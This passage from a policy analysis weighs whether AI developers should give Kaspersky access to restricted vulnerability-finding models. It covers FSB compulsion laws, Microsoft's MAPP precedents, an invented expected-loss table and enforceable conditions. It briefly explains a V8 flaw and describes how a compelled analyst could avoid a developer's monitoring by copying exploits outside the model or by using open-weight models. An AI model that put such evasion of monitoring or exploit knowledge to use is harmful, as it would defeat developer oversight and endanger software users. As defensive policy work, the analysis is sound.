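No public record shows Anthropic or OpenAI refusing Kaspersky, and Kaspersky has not said publicly whether it wants their restricted models. It would do well on the professional criteria, since its researchers have reported serious flaws to Apple and Google. It would have more trouble giving assurances about its staff, because applicants for Red Team Access attest to their own background checks, and Kaspersky once employed Denis Obrezko, the alleged former FSB officer charged in Boston.

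Kaspersky's location would probably rule out an application before anyone considered such things. As of 2025, neither developer's list of supported countries included Russia. In September of that year, Anthropic also excluded companies controlled from countries where it does not sell, wherever those companies operate. Kaspersky's British holding company would help little under that rule, because the company's headquarters and founder are in Moscow. The rule would also exclude a Russian hospital, so exclusion under it is not evidence of how Kaspersky has behaved.

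US export law is a separate obstacle, because suppliers need a licence to send American technology to the Kaspersky companies listed in 2024. Lawyers could argue about whether answering a prompt over the internet counts as sending technology, but the June 2026 directive suggests the government believes export controls can cover access to these models. The listing includes an accusation that the companies cooperated with Russian intelligence, but an AI developer that refused Kaspersky because of the listing would be following the law and might have no view of its own on the accusation.

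OpenAI's contract for Trusted Access for Cyber forbids customers to use its services for "assistance to any sanctioned entities", but does not define the term. The US Treasury sanctioned Kaspersky executives but not the company, so it is unclear whether the clause covers Kaspersky. A cautious American customer would probably assume it does, and would avoid using the model to investigate an attack jointly with Kaspersky. The ban on Kaspersky's US sales is less relevant, because it does not cover what the company buys.

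Eugene Kaspersky has talked about AI mainly as a danger and as part of his company's products. In November 2026 he said he had expected AI-assisted attacks to take five years to become much more common, but they had taken less than two, according to *卡巴斯基CEO警告：AI短期内未必毁灭人类，但正成为黑客新武器* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In May he told the Russian magazine Ekspert (2026) that the company would enter the vulnerability management market that summer. The company and Sber, Russia's largest bank, were developing a system of several AI agents for the new product to check customers' protection around the clock.

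Vulnerability management usually means finding known flaws that a customer has not yet fixed, which is much less sensitive than discovering new ones. Kaspersky has not said which AI models it uses for either task. The partnership gives Kaspersky an indirect tie to the Russian government, which controls Sber. Sber is also under US sanctions, which would make it even harder to build the product on an American model.

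Kaspersky could find new flaws without an American model. Sergei Lebed, Sber's head of cybersecurity, said in November that some models are unavailable from Russia but that open Chinese models match Western ones of the same class at offensive work. His team had found more than ten zero-days in the past month, according to Lenta.ru's *На AI Journey рассказали о защите от киберугроз нового класса* (2026). He was speaking at his employer's conference and gave no details of the flaws, so their severity is hard to judge. If he is even roughly right, refusing Kaspersky an American model would slow its search for flaws but not prevent it.

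Kaspersky may also benefit from staying away. In the May interview, Eugene Kaspersky compared relying on data services abroad to moving a country's power stations to another territory, where someone could "pull the plug". A month later, the US government did roughly that to users of Mythos 5.

### A different danger from antivirus

Antivirus software gives its vendor access to customers' files. An AI vulnerability tool can reveal flaws in programs that other people wrote, without giving the security company that uses it access to anyone's computer. Those flaws could be used against anyone who runs the programs, and most of these people may never have dealt with the company. People who distrust Kaspersky can remove its antivirus product, but they can do little about a flaw it has found in their email program if the program's maker doesn't know about it.

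Kaspersky already learns of some flaws early, and in 2024 the Department of Commerce worried that those flaws could leak to Russian hackers. With a strong AI model, Kaspersky would learn of far more. Its researchers spent months recovering the four zero-days used in Operation Triangulation, while OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could let an attacker gain extra privileges.

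The AI tool is safer in one respect, because its developer runs the model on servers it controls or can monitor. The developer can record what a security company asked and what the model answered, and it can close the account. An antivirus customer can't see why the vendor asked for a file or who read it afterwards. If Russian hackers later used a flaw, the AI developer could check whether an approved company had found it first. A match would be a good reason to investigate but wouldn't prove a leak, because the hackers might have found the same flaw with another model.

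These records are useful only if the developer keeps and examines them. Exempting a company from data retention weakens this protection, particularly if a foreign government might pressure that company. Monitoring could also put off honest applicants. After the Duqu 2.0 break-in, Kaspersky would have reason to be wary of showing an American company which programs and attacks it was studying, especially since the US government might be able to demand that information.

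### One flaw from discovery to patch

OpenAI has described a flaw that its model found in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. V8 skipped a safety check when converting certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. An attacker could use that number to reach past the end of a list in memory and read or change other data. The model found a second flaw that let an attacker break out of V8's internal sandbox. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the first flaw (CVE-2026-15903).

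A similar flaw could exist in a program that many ministries use for remote work. If a security company in Moscow somehow obtained approved access to the model, an analyst there could ask it on the first day to examine the program and receive a description of the flaw and a working exploit. Both would then be on the analyst's computer and probably in the AI developer's records. The FSB could get them by ordering the analyst to hand them over, using an informant or hacking the company. The US government could try to get them from the developer.

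A thief could also use the company's account without going through the analyst. A small group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems on the day Anthropic announced it (VPNCentral, *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, citing Bloomberg). Anthropic said it was investigating, and Capacity's *Mapping Mythos AI concerns* (2026) noted that no one had confirmed any malicious activity. The stricter login rules that both developers now impose should make this kind of theft harder, but they don't stop an authorised employee who is acting under orders.

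Over the next few days the analyst's colleagues test the exploit and write a report, making more copies of it as they work. Each copy gives the FSB another chance to obtain the exploit, and the AI developer would see none of the copying because it does not involve the model. The developer might notice if the analyst asked the model for help attacking a particular ministry, but a careful spy would use other software for that.

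The company then reports the flaw to the program's maker, whose employees and government could also leak it. A dishonest company could wait a few weeks before reporting it, and the maker would probably not find this odd, since researchers often need time to confirm a flaw. Only the AI developer's records would show when the analyst found it.

Writing the fix can take longer than finding the flaw. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. In open-source programs, the fix may appear in the public code before most users can install it, and outsiders can work out the flaw from the change. Kaspersky's report on the second quarter of 2026, summarised by SecurityLab, found that researchers were increasingly publishing working exploits before the fix was ready.

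Once the patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and any hacker can then attack ministries that are slow to install it. Stanislav Kuznetsov, a deputy chairman of Sber's management board, said that a break-in takes up to 30 hours, while approving and installing updates takes 20 days. A spy service that got the flaw from the analyst on the first day would have had it almost to itself for weeks before the patch came out.

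### Microsoft's early warnings to security vendors

Since 2008, Microsoft has given selected security vendors technical details of flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). The vendors can then have protection ready for customers who are slow to update. MAPP is the closest precedent for the new trusted-access programmes, because Microsoft also has to decide which vendors it can trust with unfixed flaws. The decision is harder for AI developers in one way, because an approved user of a model may find flaws that nobody else knows about, whereas Microsoft knows exactly which flaws it has shared and when it will fix them.

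Microsoft has excluded or restricted vendors for quite different reasons. In 2012 it removed a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from MAPP because of the company's own conduct. Exploit code that Microsoft had shared with MAPP members had appeared on a Chinese website, and Microsoft concluded that DPTech had broken its confidentiality agreement.

Microsoft removed Positive Technologies from its list of MAPP members after the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian company in April 2021 over its alleged support for the FSB. The company denied wrongdoing, and Microsoft did not publicly accuse it of leaking anything from the programme. American companies generally may not deal with a sanctioned business, so the removal shows little about what Microsoft believed. The Treasury has not sanctioned Kaspersky as a company, so this precedent does not apply to it directly.

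The 2025 restrictions followed attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft blamed hackers linked to China and dated the first attempts to 7 July, the day before it released its first patches. MAPP members had received details of the flaws in the preceding two weeks, which led to suspicions of a leak. The timing supports that suspicion, but a researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May, and the attackers could have discovered the flaws independently.

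That August, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped giving some members "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, as China has done since 2021, would instead receive a general written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft based the restriction on this legal duty, so it did not have to show that any of these companies had leaked.

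Kaspersky's position under such a rule would be debatable. The FSB law that Kaj Hober and Peter Maggs examined obliges a company to help when the agency asks, but doesn't require it to report every flaw. The FSB could still use the law to obtain a flaw it wanted.

Microsoft reduced the risk by giving these vendors fewer details and sharing them later. Anthropic is trying something similar by giving customers a patch or an alert without direct access to Mythos. This works best when customers scan their own code. If a security company could scan someone else's program this way, a suggested patch would still show a skilled reader where the flaw was.

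## How much a vendor's state ties should count in granting access

Unlike Microsoft, an AI developer has to approve or refuse a security company before anyone knows what the company will find. The developer could exclude every company that a hostile government can compel, judge each company by what it has done, or grant access with limits based on the remaining risk. These approaches lead to different decisions about Kaspersky.

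### Excluding companies by jurisdiction

A government can compel a company to help it even if the company has never done anything wrong. The Department of Commerce relied on this when it banned Kaspersky's US sales, and American courts had already accepted that Congress could act on a risk without proof of misuse. The argument applies to AI vulnerability tools with little change. A clean record may only mean that the FSB has not needed the company's help yet, and the FSB may save its demands for a war. A rule based on jurisdiction is also easy to apply, because the AI developer needs no secret intelligence and does not have to accuse anyone.

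Uren (2025) goes further in *When the Chips Were Down, Russian Cybersecurity Picked a Side*, arguing that all security companies are "inherently patriotic" and will support their own country under pressure, so a truly global security company is no longer possible. He bases this on three companies in Russia, where refusing the state is dangerous. His claim is therefore reasonable for Russian companies but weakly supported for companies elsewhere.

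Recent changes in Russia strengthen the case for exclusion. In December 2025 a committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved an amendment that would let the FSB take copies of any organisation's databases if it needs them for its work. An order from the head of the FSB, a deputy or a regional chief would be enough. According to Interfax's *FSB to gain access to copies of Russian organizations' databases* (2025), law enforcement had until then generally needed a court decision, apart from special rules for areas such as communications.

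The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *putin Has Turned the fsb into a State Within a State* (2026) reports that the power took effect on 1 April 2026. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a motive to portray the FSB as all-powerful, but the date matches the one in the bill. A security company's list of unfixed flaws is a database, so the FSB could presumably use the power to demand a copy.

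Russian lawmakers have also considered a law that would make researchers and security companies report every flaw to the state without being asked, as well as to the software's maker or the network's owner (Cimpanu, 2025, *Russian bill would require researchers to report bugs to the FSB*). The FSB would be one of three agencies running the system, and people who failed to report could face criminal charges. Cimpanu's account relies on unnamed sources who spoke to the Russian magazine RBC, and no official draft was available at the time.

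The bill's fate is still uncertain. Anton Nemkin, a member of the Duma, told RIA Novosti in June 2026 that the government had a revised package of rules for "white hat" hackers, who look for flaws so they can be fixed. He did not say whether the package included a duty to report flaws to the FSB.

China already requires software flaws to be reported within 48 hours. Cimpanu writes that Chinese hacking groups have used far more zero-days since that law took effect. The law may have contributed, though the groups could also have become better at finding flaws themselves.

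### Judging companies by their conduct

Kaspersky has argued since 2017 that governments are punishing it for its origins without proof of wrongdoing. Whether or not Kaspersky is innocent, the best argument for judging vendors by conduct is that a rule based on country treats a company that reports iPhone flaws to Apple the same as one that builds exploits for the FSB, which gives neither a reason to behave better. Such a rule also excludes defenders who see attacks that American companies may miss, such as those on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America.

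Russian companies differ a great deal, according to Sherman's (2025) CNA study, *Hacking and Firewalls Under Siege*. A developer who judged companies by their conduct could refuse Positive Technologies access because of its alleged work for Russian intelligence and still consider Kaspersky.

The market-research company ABI Research makes a broader version of the argument in *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing*, warning that too much politics in cybersecurity weakens countries' defences. This is an opinion without evidence about any particular vendor, so it adds little to the case for Kaspersky.

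A company's good conduct in normal times is a poor guide to how it would behave under threat. An analyst in Moscow who has honestly reported a hundred flaws might still hand over the next one if an FSB officer threatens the analyst's family. The company's record is a reason to think it would not volunteer its findings, but it is much weaker evidence that the company could refuse to give them up.

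### Limiting access to match the risk

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) endorses graded access, arguing that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes a more detailed scheme. Developers would promote wide use of models with low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to nearly everyone. They would choose defenders by how securely each could use the model and how many others depend on that defender. A company with Kaspersky's customers and skills would mostly do well by these criteria, but it would do badly on secure use if that includes keeping its findings from its own government.

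Even at the most restrictive level, a company refused access could still benefit from a very capable model without using it. *Asymmetry by Design* describes one scheme in which the model's operator tests other organisations' defences for them.

In October 2026 Anthropic told applicants that it considered the risk that access "could be compelled", along with their legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. By early December Anthropic's page no longer included this list. The company may still have been considering these risks, but applicants had less idea of why it might refuse them.

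### Which evidence matters for AI tools

Some of the evidence about Kaspersky helps in judging both antivirus software and AI tools, but some has little to do with what would happen to a newly discovered flaw in someone else's program.

Proven misuse is the strongest evidence against a vendor. If investigators showed that one had passed a confidential flaw to hackers, as Microsoft concluded DPTech had, a developer would have good reason to refuse it access, whatever its nationality. Nobody has publicly proved anything comparable about Kaspersky.

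The law on compulsion ranks next because it shows what the FSB could obtain in future, whether a customer's file or a list of flaws. But it is not evidence of what a company has already done, and it does not distinguish Kaspersky from any other company in Moscow.

Contracts and staff links rank below the law because their significance depends on the work involved. For antivirus, the main worry was an employee who could issue signatures or open customers' files. For an AI tool, the most worrying link is a customer who buys exploits, since that customer would want what the model produces. Positive Technologies' alleged work for Russian intelligence therefore counts heavily, while a contract to supply firewalls counts for little. Kaspersky's emails about protecting websites for the FSB show that the company worked with the agency, but not that it traded in software flaws.

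Official accusations without published evidence, such as the one the Bureau of Industry and Security made against three Kaspersky companies, are harder to weigh. A formal finding deserves more weight than a remark by an unnamed official because the government is accountable for it, but outsiders can't check either one.

The anonymous reports from 2017 are mostly about searches of customers' computers, which an AI vulnerability tool does not perform. They still matter if they are right that Russian hackers were inside Kaspersky's network, because hackers who can read the company's malware collection might also reach its list of unfixed flaws.

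Kaspersky's audits mattered mainly for its antivirus software. Inspections of its source code, its Swiss data centres and its system for releasing signatures reveal little about who in the company can open a report on an unfixed flaw in Chrome. An AI developer would need an audit of who can open such reports and how quickly the company passes them on.

A good research record is the best evidence that access would be useful but the weakest evidence that it would be safe, because a company working for the FSB could report some flaws and keep others. The dates of past reports could also show how long the company usually waits before reporting a flaw, which hardly mattered to antivirus customers but is very important in deciding whether to grant access to AI vulnerability tools.

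### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers can show how these considerations fit together. Call the benefit of giving a security company access *B*. It includes the flaws the company would help fix and the attacks it would help stop. Call the harm *H* if a hostile government gets the company's findings while they are still usable. The expected loss is then:

**H × chance the state asks × chance it then obtains the findings × chance they are still unpatched**

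Each chance assumes the earlier steps have happened. The developer should grant access if the expected loss is smaller than *B*. In every row of this table, *H* is ten times *B*.

| Case | State asks | State obtains findings | Still unpatched | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2B | Refuse |
| Company cleared of past wrongdoing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25B | Refuse |
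| Findings go to maintainers first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2B | Grant |
| Maintainers first, but patching is slow | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2B | Refuse |
| Law requires immediate reports to the state | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 9B | Refuse |
| Full access, but the state rarely asks | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4B | Grant |

Clearing the company of past wrongdoing makes the developer more confident that the company would resist a state request. The estimated chance that it would comply falls from 0.8 to 0.5, but would have to fall below 0.4 to change the decision. A chance that low is hard to believe for a Moscow company facing an FSB order, however honest its managers are.

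Sending the findings first to the maintainers of the affected software makes a much bigger difference. The FSB may still ask for the findings and the company may still comply, but by then most of the flaws are fixed. With the other numbers unchanged, this arrangement justifies access if no more than a quarter of the findings are still unpatched when the FSB gets them.

The figure of 0.05 is optimistic. If the company receives a finding at the same moment as the maintainer, the FSB can demand it that day. To prevent that, the developer would have to withhold the finding from the company until most users had installed a fix. The delay would also reduce the benefit, because the company could not help check the flaw or protect its customers in the meantime. Even if the benefit fell by half, to 0.5B, it would still exceed the expected loss of 0.2B.

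The size of the harm can also reverse the decision. If *H* were only four times *B*, the expected loss from full access would be 0.8*B*, and the developer should grant it. If *H* were sixty times *B*, the expected loss would be 1.2*B* even under the maintainers-first arrangement. The developer should therefore decide differently about a flaw in a little-used photo editor than about one in the software that runs a power grid.

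The formula can also mislead if the developer treats the three chances as fixed. Suppose investigators proved that the company had spied for the FSB, raising the second chance to 1. If findings went to maintainers first, the expected loss would be only 0.25B, so the developer should apparently still grant access. But if the developer relied on the company to pass the findings on, a dishonest company could hide the best ones. The third chance might then return to 0.5, and the loss would rise to 2.5B. Past conduct therefore matters much more for conditions the company has to carry out itself than for those the developer can enforce.

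The FSB would also choose which flaws to ask for. It would want flaws in programs its targets use, especially flaws that are slow to be fixed, so the findings it obtained would be more dangerous than average. The formula also omits theft. If hackers had a 10% chance of stealing the findings, and half were still unpatched, theft would add 0.5B to the expected loss. Vendors in every country face this risk.

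### Exposed customers and open-weight models

Refusing Kaspersky access also affects its customers, most of whom have no connection with Russian intelligence. *Asymmetry by Design* warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use powerful AI against organisations whose defenders cannot get it. An American decision to refuse Kaspersky could put a Brazilian hospital that uses its products in this position.

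Some of the benefit would reach that hospital anyway. If an American company finds a flaw in Chrome and Google fixes it, Kaspersky's customers get the fix too. In August 2026 Anthropic set aside $35 million in model credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, which people use whatever antivirus they have. But these fixes do not address flaws in Kaspersky's own product or in software from small local companies that nobody else is checking, and they do not help Kaspersky's analysts understand a new attack on the hospital.

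Kaspersky could also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that access limits cannot stop a determined adversary from using open models nearly as capable as the best models, stealing a model, or building its own.

This makes the decision less important but does not necessarily change it. Suppose an open-weight model could find 60% of the flaws in the example. Access to the American model would then add only the other 40%, with a benefit of 0.4B and an expected loss of 0.8B, so the developer should still refuse full access.

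The argument is stronger if the company would use supervised access instead of the open model. A company using an open model keeps no records for an outside developer and does not have to send its findings to anyone. In the example, using the open model would bring a benefit of 0.6B and a loss of 1.2B, while supervised access would bring the full benefit and a loss of 0.2B. But the company could use both. If the FSB ordered it to look for flaws in a particular ministry's software, it would use the open model, because nobody would be monitoring it.

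### American companies have state ties too

Kaspersky's defenders can fairly ask why only Russian state ties should count. According to SecurityLab, the *Financial Times* reported in June 2026 that the NSA was using Claude Mythos to plan hacking operations abroad. Antipov (2026) adds in *Самую закрытую модель Anthropic дали разведке* that Anthropic reportedly sent about six engineers to help the agency integrate the model into its work. This account is second-hand, and neither organisation has officially said how the NSA uses the model. If it is right, the NSA's access fits poorly with Anthropic's caution about applicants who mainly serve intelligence agencies.

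The US government also wants reports of flaws that AI finds. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes Gold Eagle, which the White House created by executive order as a clearinghouse for such flaws and which the Treasury helps manage. It presents Gold Eagle as optional for companies, an important difference from the reporting duty proposed in Russia. Still, officials who collect unfixed flaws to repair them may be tempted to use a few for spying.

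Western governments can also compel companies. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that customers store in iCloud. The *Washington Post* revealed the order and reported that it covered users anywhere in the world. Uren writes that Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers and challenged the order in court. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

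In the Apple case, a democratic government issued a secret order that could have affected people in other countries. But Apple was able to fight it, the press found out, and an allied government objected, none of which a company in Moscow could expect. It is reasonable to treat secret compulsion as less likely for an American or British company than for a Russian one, but still possible.

How much state ties should count also depends on whose security the developer wants to protect. The United States has promoted "trusted vendors", companies that are supposed to be harder to coerce because they are based in democracies. Sherman (2025), in *Russia's Cyber Firms Are Getting Rich During War*, supports the idea but acknowledges that many countries do not automatically distrust Russian products, and that some actively distrust the United States. A ministry in Brazil could apply the same formula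 to an American vendor and assign a higher probability to a request from Washington.

The objection that a jurisdiction rule is not neutral is correct. But an American developer need not give a Russian company the same access as an American one, because the developer is responsible for the harm its own model could do. It should, however, apply the same test to American companies. An American company that builds exploits for a government also poses a risk, because its customer would want the model's findings.

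### Evidence the company cannot answer

Kaspersky cannot properly answer the accusation that it cooperated with Russian intelligence, because the US government has not said what the company allegedly did. A company in this position can only deny the accusation in general terms, and it would do so whether it was innocent or guilty.

In a case like Kaspersky's, the developer does not need the secret evidence to refuse full access. If that evidence were conclusive, it would raise the second probability in the example from 0.8 to 1 and the expected loss from 2B to 2.5B, but the developer should refuse even at 2B. It could therefore cite the public reason for refusing, that Russia can compel the company, without suggesting that the company has spied. Kaspersky could at least respond to that reason by moving the relevant staff out of Russia.

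Secret evidence matters more when the company is in a country whose government rarely compels companies to help it, because there the evidence could turn an approval into a refusal. If it does, the developer should tell the applicant which general concern led to the refusal, even if it cannot reveal the details. The applicant would need to respond very differently depending on whether the concern was its ownership, staff, customers or past misuse.

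Commercial interests are another reason to want an explanation. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets developers limit dangerous uses while making money from their best models. ABI Research says restricted access strengthens companies that are already large. Some of Kaspersky's competitors have had access since April. If a developer refuses a smaller competitor without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it was protecting the public or its business partners.

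### Conditions a developer could enforce

The safest useful access would probably be for checking Kaspersky's own code. In October 2026 Anthropic said that anyone using its general models could look for flaws in their own source code, although its regional rules would still exclude Kaspersky. The possible harm is smaller because the FSB could already try to reach Kaspersky's customers through updates, without a flaw. If *H* were only twice *B*, the expected loss at the example's original probabilities would be 0.4*B*, and the developer should grant access.

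The developer would have to check that the code belonged to the company. Having a copy of the source code does not prove ownership, since anyone can download open-source software. Commercial products also contain open-source components that many other programs use. A flaw in one of those components should be reported to its maintainers before the company sees it.

A testing company outside Russia could use the model to examine Kaspersky's product and give Kaspersky only the results. Kaspersky's analysts would then be unable to use the model to search a ministry's email program for vulnerabilities. Anthropic allows this arrangement with separate approval, though US export controls and OpenAI's sanctions clause might be obstacles.

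If a developer did allow such a company to use the model directly, it could choose which employees had access. For its two higher access levels, Anthropic accepts only members of the team named in the application. A developer could require everyone on that team to live outside Russia and forbid them to share findings with colleagues in Moscow. It could check where people logged in from, but it could not fully check whether they shared findings.

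Logs would help the developer notice searches outside the approved work, but only if someone reads them. A company that a foreign government can compel should therefore not be exempt from data retention. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks on applicants "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", so the developer should supervise companies after approving them.

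A vendor's promise to report problems is less useful when a state can secretly order it to hand over its findings. OpenAI requires customers in its trusted-access programme to tell it when important information in their application changes, and to report any suspected unauthorised access immediately. An FSB officer who demanded a company's findings would be unlikely to let it send that report, so the developer should not take silence as a sign that nothing has happened.

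Both developers can also withdraw access. OpenAI may suspend a customer whenever it thinks this is necessary for security, without a refund. Withdrawing access is quick and requires no proof in court, so it is a good response to suspicious searches or a change in the law. If Russia did require companies to report every flaw to the FSB, a developer should immediately end any arrangement that told a Russian company about flaws before they were fixed. The developer could not take back what the company already knew, so from the start it should release only a few findings at a time and wait until users have installed the fixes before releasing more.
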